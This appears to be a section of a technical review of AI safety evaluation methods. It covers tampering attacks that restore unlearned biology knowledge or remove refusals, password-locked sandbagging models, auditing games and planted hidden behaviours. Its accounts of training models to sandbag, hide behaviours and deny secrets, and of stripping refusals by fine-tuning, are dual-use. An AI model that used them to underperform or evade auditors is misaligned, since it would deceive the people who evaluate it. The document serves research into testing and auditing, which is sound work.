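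A high attack success rate refutes the claim that the safeguards stop the kind of attacker tested, provided that someone has checked the successes. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand because their reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to raise its score against one defence by repeating a phrase many times. A high rate does not show that the model is less safe than another model that faced fewer attempts, and it may not mean that a typical attempt is likely to work. Human competitors beat every challenge in the twelve-defence study, but fewer than one in 300 submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching.

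## Fine-tuning and other changes to the model itself

A tester who has a model's weights can change the model instead of searching for a prompt that gets past its training. Researchers call this tampering, and it takes three main forms:

- Fine-tuning can adjust all of the model's weights a little at each training step. LoRA, a cheaper version, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.
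- Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. It adds no information, but it can break whatever was suppressing a behaviour.
- Activation changes also leave the weights alone. The tester uses gradients to find a pattern of numbers that makes a chosen kind of answer more likely when added to the network's intermediate calculations.

Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model, so a test that tampers with one imitates a real attack. The reason for tampering is less direct when users can only send the model text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares it to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. Testers can't try every prompt, but if a little tampering brings out a harmful ability, the ability was probably already in the model, and an untried prompt might bring it out too.

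### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model during training with each. They also included one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Random guessing scores about 25%.

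Each model then underwent eleven attacks. Five changed the input: two used gradients to find strings of text, one searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, one had another language model write and revise strings, and one was a handwritten prompt announcing an answer key. The other six were tampering attacks: two kinds of activation change, pruning, LoRA fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Every attack had to work on all questions at once, so it couldn't succeed by forcing the right letter on one of them.

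The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Across the eight methods, the best input attack added between 1 and 14 percentage points, and the best tampering attack added between 8 and 47. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also severely damaged the model's conversational ability, lowering its score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

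The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a further check, Che et al. had colleagues at the AI Security Institute run an input attack whose details were not disclosed to them. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. They therefore describe fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what input attacks can achieve, meaning one that usually does not understate it. It is not a guaranteed upper limit, since it was too low for five models.

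A second experiment tested nine published variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with anything. Fine-tuning again beat the five input attacks on every variant except the compliant one, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. The estimate was therefore conservative for single-turn attacks but not for Cascade, the strongest attack in the study.

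Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results help predict how well the most successful input attack will do on a new model. They fitted linear regressions to the models from all but one unlearning method and predicted the results for the remaining one. The best set of four input attacks gave predictions with r = 0.77, and the best set of four that could include tampering attacks gave r = 0.83. Part of this gain may come from having more sets to choose from. Holding out one of the six input attacks leaves five possible sets of four, and adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

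The predictions also depended on the test. When the AI Security Institute gave the models a different set of biology questions, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio added little to what the plain WMDP-Bio score already predicted about performance on those questions. Results from pruning and from fine-tuning on encyclopedia text improved the predictions somewhat more than the rest.

### Whether the attacks share a mechanism

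If all eleven attacks exploit the same weakness, their agreement is much weaker evidence than eleven separate confirmations. Che and colleagues examined this with principal component analysis, which measures how many separate patterns a table of numbers contains.

In their table, each model is a row of eleven numbers, the points it regained under each attack. The first principal component is the weighted sum of those numbers that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If two attacks always produce gains in the same proportion, one component captures all the variation, because either gain reveals the other. If the gains are unrelated and equally spread out, each component captures half. For k attacks with equally spread gains and the same correlation r between every pair, where r is not negative,

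share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With eleven attacks, a correlation of 0.5 gives the first component 55% of the variation, and a correlation of zero gives it 9%.

Three components captured 89% of the variation in the attacks' gains across the 65 models. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks work through related mechanisms. The figure is weak evidence for that, partly because they describe centring the gains but not putting the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with widely varying gains count for more. If the gains from two fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points and those from the other nine attacks had a standard deviation of 3, the two fine-tuning attacks would supply 85% of the total variance. Three components would then capture at least 86% even if all eleven attacks were unrelated. These numbers are invented, but the real fine-tuning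 gains were also much larger than the gains from prompts, and the first component mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

The attacks' gains also depend on how much each model has forgotten. Every attack gains few points on a model that has forgotten little, because there is little to regain, while successful attacks have more room to gain on a model that has forgotten a lot. Even two attacks that work in completely different ways would therefore produce correlated gains across models saved at different stages of unlearning. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with more successful unlearning, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

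The 65 models are also closer to eight independent cases than to 65, because they all come from one base model and most are successive versions from eight training runs. In the experiment on refusal, three components captured 96% of the variation, but there were only nine models. Centred data from nine models have at most eight components, so the three largest must capture at least three eighths of the variation, and in random data they would typically capture well over half.

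In an appendix, Che and colleagues interpret the same data almost the opposite way, concluding that tampering adds information because it probes models through different mechanisms. The gains from the input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, while those from tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with the input attacks. These correlations are better evidence than the 89% because they don't depend on the scale of the gains. They suggest that the five input attacks are close to being one method, and that fine-tuning is at least partly a different one. This applies only to models descended from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

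### Larger models and other families

Later work has shown that tampering is effective on many other models. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to remove refusals rather than restore forgotten knowledge. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one whose answers scored as most harmful on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards compliance, specificity and convincingness.

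They accepted only configurations that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, the search could choose a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its knowledge. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, for example, reduced its knowledge score from 59% to 18% when harmfulness was the only goal.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. Larger models were no safer. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

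Some patterns differed between model families. After tampering, Qwen3 models that had been through the developer's later stages of training generally gave less harmful answers than the base models, whereas in the Llama 3 family such models gave slightly more harmful ones. This is a good reason not to generalise from the single base model that Che and colleagues used.

Hossain and colleagues did not compare tampering with input attacks, so their results don't show whether tampering predicts how well prompts succeed on these models. The results do suggest that tampering would be a poor way to rank the models, since the undefended ones with 7 to 8 billion weights all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious tampering. Prompt-only attacks can separate models much more widely, as the differences in the cost of universal jailbreaks showed. A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks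 an ability should test it with tampering, because few such claims survive it, but tampering is close to useless for showing that one deployed model refuses more reliably than another.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The argument for tampering with a text-only model assumes that the model already had the harmful ability. If fine-tuning taught it the answers, the result doesn't show what a user could get with a prompt.

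Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. On this view, fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities the model already had. But fine-tuning can also teach new ones, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method alone doesn't show which has happened. Imitating examples can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, if the examples are good enough, while reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs) may only make existing behaviour more common. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*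 (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), the same open-weight model gained more when a stronger model had written its training examples, so some of the gain may have come from the stronger model rather than from abilities the open-weight model already had.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) argues that there is no reliable baseline for judging how quickly a model recovers unlearned knowledge. Remembering should be faster than learning, but if a model regains its old accuracy after 50 steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that never had the knowledge would take. A developer can also design an unlearning method to make later training slow.

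One way around this is to fine-tune on text that can't contain the answers. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance of models that had supposedly forgotten the material. Che and colleagues similarly found that a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on those extracts is very unlikely to have taught the model that much hazardous biology.

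Deeb and Roger used a more exact control. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of different events. They then split the facts into two groups, T and V, retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Because the facts in T don't reveal those in V, any improvement on V must come from information still in the weights. Formally, if Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, complete removal requires the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) to be zero. That means the weights would be no different, on average, if the true answer had been different.

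For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, retraining on T after any of the three unlearning methods in the main comparison brought accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio, the recovery rate, slightly overstates how much knowledge returned because it counts correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%. Subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing lowers the recovery rate to about 81%. Without that correction, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 36%.

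Deeb and Roger checked that retraining a model on some facts does not itself teach it the others. They invented names and birthdays and retrained an ordinary model on some of them. It scored at most 31% on the rest, not far above chance. In another test, they taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. Retraining recovered little for two of the three unlearning methods. Knowledge planted by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. This is a reason for caution about experiments on deliberately altered models, such as password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

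The T and V test can prove that an unlearning method hid knowledge, but not that it removed it. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on the facts in T would not uncover those in V. The test also doesn't work for skills. Learning one date doesn't teach a model an unrelated date, but learning to write one program helps it write another, so a gain on V could be new learning.

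Models that never had the knowledge provide a baseline for how quickly fine-tuning can teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text about hazardous biology. The models still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about it (a token is a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not change how much they knew about it, but it quickly restored the knowledge of models that had learned the material and then gone through unlearning. By comparison, the gains that Che and colleagues got in 50 steps or fewer look like recovery rather than new learning, although the two groups used different base models.

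Tampering can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without revealing or teaching any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues found that activation changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on a version that presented each answer separately. They suspect the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Even training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. A gain on a multiple-choice test is therefore convincing only if a tester confirms it in another format, or shows that the same tampering doesn't help a model that never had the knowledge.

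The controls are strong evidence that tampering revealed factual knowledge in the unlearned models, but they don't settle the question for complex skills, such as planning an attack. Refusals raise a separate problem. The 64 harmful examples that Hossain and colleagues used are too few to teach a model how to answer a wide range of harmful requests, so the model probably had the knowledge already, but the training made it willing to answer.

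### How much the training run matters

A single fine-tuning run uses one dataset, one training length and one random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with no harmful content. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the seed, and sent the model 440 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data.

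Every combination of settings made the models comply with more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The dataset, the number of passes and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are) also affected the results, but differently for each of the two models. The finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals therefore holds across these changes, but no single figure reliably measures the size of the effect.

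Fine-tuning did far less damage when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with ones that Llama had produced itself, so the content of the answers matters more than the act of training. A tester can fine-tune a model on its own answers as a control for side effects of the procedure.

The results were different for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Its share of harmful answers fell after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. An outside evaluator who fine-tunes a closed model this way is testing the service as well as the model, so a reassuring result may not show what would happen if someone stole the weights.

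Random variation also affects searches for the worst case. Choosing the most harmful of 40 configurations, as Hossain and colleagues did, tends to select one whose score was partly due to chance. That is reasonable for imitating an attacker, who can also keep the best of 40 attempts, but a tester who wants a precise figure should retrain with the chosen configuration and measure again.

### Whether good behaviour survives harmful training

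Fine-tuning can also test how firmly training has established a propensity. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the training data to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far each one's scores fell.

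| Evaluation | Fall without the reinforcement learning | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medicine, so the harmful training worked on both. They differed mainly on the three evaluations outside medicine, where the model with the extra training lost 0.26 points less on average.

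The comparison can't show that rewarding good traits caused this, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Their test with prompts was fairer because it used a comparison model with equal training but no reward for the traits. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The model trained on good traits did better under both methods, but only the prompt test links that benefit to the reward for those traits.

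The fine-tuning was also a mild challenge, because it aimed at bad medical advice and nobody adjusted it to do as much damage as possible elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues showed how much attack strength can matter when they tested Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, on Qwen3-8B. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defence they tried.

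## Testing elicitation methods on models with a known hidden property

The more likely an elicitation method is to detect a problem, the stronger the evidence when it finds none. To estimate that likelihood, researchers need a positive control, a model known to have the problem. They can train a model to have a hidden property, such as a concealed skill or a secret loyalty, and then test which elicitation methods reveal it. They also need to test the methods on ordinary models, because a method that flags every model would find every planted property.

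### Password-locked models

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows how much ability a model is hiding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by building password-locked models. For programming, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, a capable programming model, on solutions by GPT-4, and used the resulting model to write strong answers.
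2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to imitate those answers. It attempted the problems but usually got them wrong.
3. They built a training set that paired prompts containing the password with strong answers, and prompts without it with weak ones.
4. They trained Deepseek-7B-Coder on this set, so that it programmed well with the password and badly without it.
5. They tried to restore the ability without using the password.

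The score with the password shows how much ability there is to find, so researchers can report what share of the gap a method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

A model that scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation has a recovery of 75%.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored ability in other areas.

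Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outscored Llama-7B but often remained well below their own scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It restored most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so well that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, since testers may have no good demonstrations of a task that people cannot do themselves.

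### Restoring abilities by changing activations

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried to unlock models without changing their weights. They recorded a model's activations with and without the password on about 40 questions, and took the average difference as a direction v. At a few layers of the network, they then replaced each activation h with

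h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

The middle term removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term adds t\*, its average position when the model answers honestly. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position passed about +31, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, as some simpler methods do, would therefore not unlock this model.

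Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method, called grafting, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did better than with the password. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%.

The comparison favours grafting, because the honest activations came from runs with the password, and an auditor who had the password could just type it in. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Grafting also recovered roughly none of the gap in password-locked models when the direction came from a different kind of sandbagging, in models prompted to underperform.

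Circuit-breaking trains a model to scramble its internal representations when the password is missing. It defeated both grafting and fine-tuning in models that Le and colleagues built. On a circuit-broken model from another group, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when a program compared the probabilities of the answer letters. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%.

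In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small adjustments to some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. They chose heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads during sandbagging. On two password-locked Mistral models, this raised accuracy to about 52%, while full fine-tuning reached 28% on one and 18% on the other. These accuracies are not directly comparable with the recovery rates for grafting, which are shares of the gap.

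Fine-tuning probably did so badly here because it used too few demonstrations. The main experiments used four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. In another test, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions averaged 64% with four demonstrations and 74% with sixteen, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 19 points to 2. A tester who fine-tunes a model once on a handful of examples could easily miss an ability it has.

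The two Mistral models were also easy to unlock with prompts. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%, about the same as changing the attention heads did. These models are therefore poor evidence that an auditor needs access to a model's internals. The head method itself relied on a prompting trick. Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer in some runs, then used those runs as a substitute for honest behaviour.

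### An auditing game with innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could find sandbagging models without accusing benign ones. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify which ones did without knowing how the red team had trained them. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

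The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. The last two columns show the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model at the end of each phase.

| Model | What the red team did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a much smaller model on most tests unless a password was present | 25% | 96% |
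| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking challenges when the list of tools had its usual formatting | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger | 95% | 95% |

Of the five models, the blue team classified one correctly without training and two with it. Calling all five benign would have been correct for three. After the first phase, the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its stated probabilities were probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

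Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar but cast suspicion on benign models |
| Prompts intended to raise scores | Improved some benign models more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Sandbagging models gave themselves away no more often than benign ones |
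| Probes trained to detect deception | Correct about Cedar, no use on Oak, and prone to false alarms |
| Probes trained to detect sandbagging\* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights\* | Small, inconsistent gains, even in models that were not sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can interpret\* | Some suspicious features, but possibly also false alarms |
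| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both sandbagging models but also improved some benign ones |
| Training on an answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Improved no model's scores |

Training on a correct answer from the same test was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores above those it got with the password, which is how the blue team caught Cedar sandbagging. It would probably have exposed Oak too, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Sandbagging had lowered the score by only about 13 points, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging.

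Benign models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after training, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

These false alarms matter less for a claim about capability. A developer can train every model on a correct answer and use the higher score, without deciding whether the lower one was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but it doesn't show whether a model is honest. It also requires a correct answer to a very similar problem, since training on other tests did not expose Oak.

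The deception probes were right about Cedar on many tests, but the blue team didn't rely on them. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab, and the team had no good way to tell such false alarms from real signs of deception.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. The red team had made one of the sandbagging models by training it on answers from a model told to underperform, and the resulting model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar copied the errors of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

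### AuditBench and hidden behaviours

Five models are too few to measure how well a method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. The models were also trained not to confess, either with only examples of keeping the secret or with those examples plus penalties for confessing. Combining these methods produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

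Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 tool configurations. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The score therefore does not measure false alarms, and the test included no benign models.

| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
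| Chat, plus writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuing a reply that the investigator started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the investigator used the tools badly. It never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have, and when it started a reply for the model, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. Changing activations to encourage honesty hurt the investigation because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

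Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. In this second, harder group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

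The helper tools therefore lead mostly because of their results on models trained on documents. Having these models continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably in part because they had learned the behaviour from raw text. Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on models trained with penalties for confessing.

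### Secrets that one method can reveal

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying knowing it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in a computer encoding, and a third gave advice suited to the user's gender. A small auditor model then tried to guess the secret from the output of each elicitation technique.

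In all three settings, the best techniques had the auditor write the start of a message and let the model finish it, but how well they worked depended on the secret. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender (random guessing would get the gender right half the time). Almost nothing worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, though asking the model to finish the message in another language improved the results noticeably. Reading activations also helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain any trace of it.

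### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

The main objection to all of these experiments is that a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. An earlier draft of the study of secrets gives direct evidence that it can be easier. In that draft, tools that read activations were very successful at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues later traced this to the training data, all of which was related to the secret. After they mixed in ten times as many ordinary conversations, these tools largely failed when the auditor asked for the word directly.

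Other planted properties may have similar weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a natural behaviour could be more spread out. Password-locked models follow a simple rule and are trained to perform well on the hidden task when given the password, which may keep the ability easy to elicit. A model sandbagging for its own reasons might also adapt to attempts to expose it.

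There are also reasons to expect natural sandbagging to be easier to find than trained sandbagging. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to sandbag without reasoning about it. A current model that sandbagged naturally would probably have to work out in writing when and how to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning. Cedar may also have had no internal representation of its underperformance, which would give a deception probe less to detect.

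One reply is to train the property in from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with a password lock, training small models from scratch on a toy task of applying functions to digits. The models could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had acquired the lock through fine-tuning. This suggests that the original results were not just an artefact of fine-tuning, although models with 18 million weights are weak evidence about much larger ones.

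Le and colleagues used rewards to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, with no password involved. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families when the models answered with a single letter. But when a model wrote longer answers, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct ones in three of four training runs. Nobody has tested grafting on sandbagging that arose naturally.

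Researchers can also plant the same property in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. A method that works on all versions is more likely to work on a property that arose naturally. But no tool in AuditBench improved much on chat across all four training combinations, so the results are better evidence that success rates depend on the training recipe than that any particular tool is best.

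If natural properties are at least as hard to find as planted ones, a method that misses planted properties is unlikely to find natural ones. If they are at least as easy to find, a method that finds planted properties should find natural ones too. Nobody knows which is true, partly because so few natural cases are known. Suppose a method finds 95% of planted properties and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a model, the odds that the model has a planted property fall to a twentieth of what they were. But if the method finds only half of natural properties, the same result only halves the odds that the model has a natural one.

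## What makes two methods independent

If two methods both find no failures in a model, the second result may be as informative as the first, or it may add nothing because both methods miss the same failures.

### The argument from agreement

Testers who support a finding with several methods usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Several methods gave the same result.
2. If the result were false, these methods would be unlikely to agree.
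3. So the result is probably true.

Schupbach and many other philosophers discuss a famous use of the argument in physics. Jean Perrin cited the consistent results from thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance) as evidence that atoms exist.

Anyone can check the first premise by comparing the results, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. For example, two safety tests that pass every model will always agree, even if every model is dangerous.

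Perrin's case was unusually favourable because a faulty measurement could have given almost any number, so thirteen faulty measurements were very unlikely to give the same one by chance. But many safety tests return only a pass or a fail. If two such tests are wrong about the same unsafe model, both have passed it, so they must agree.

Wimsatt supported the argument by calculating that if n methods each go wrong independently with probability p, they all go wrong with probability pⁿ. Three independent methods that are each wrong 30% of the time are all wrong 2.7% of the time. The probability that an agreed result is false is somewhat higher, because agreement excludes the cases in which some methods are right and others wrong. If the tests return only a pass or a fail, and the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, an agreed result is false with probability 0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³), or about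 7%.

The calculation is badly wrong if the errors are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques for making AI safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques are redundant. The paper is about making models safe rather than testing them, but the same arithmetic applies to tests.

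### Conditional independence

These calculations assume conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, the error of one method tells you nothing about the error of another. Let H be the hypothesis that a model is safe, in the sense that it has no failure of the kind under test, and let E₁ and E₂ be passes on two tests. The tests are conditionally independent if

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H)

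and the same equation holds for unsafe models. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a safe model always passes each of two tests, and an unsafe model passes each one half the time. If the tests are conditionally independent, an unsafe model passes both 25% of the time, so two passes multiply the odds of safety by 1/0.25 = 4. If the tests make identical errors, an unsafe model passes both 50% of the time, so two passes multiply the odds by only 2, just as one pass would. Starting from even odds, a tester would put the chance that the model is safe at 80% after two independent passes, but at 67% if the tests make identical errors.

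Good tests that are conditionally independent should still tend to agree across a mixture of safe and unsafe models, because both respond to whether a model is safe. If half the models in this example are safe, each test passes 75% of all the models. If the results were unrelated, 56% of models would pass both tests, but with conditionally independent tests, 62.5% do. A correlation between two methods is therefore not enough to show that they share errors. To find out, a tester has to look at the unsafe models separately, which requires knowing which ones they are.

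Without conditional independence, two pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis can together count against it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) gives the example of a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla, California. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, but only 20% have both. Among the others, all three figures are 40%. Finding a blond hair from the murderer raises the probability that they come from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and finding type A blood alone does the same. Finding both lowers it to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common.

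### Why separate methods miss the same failures

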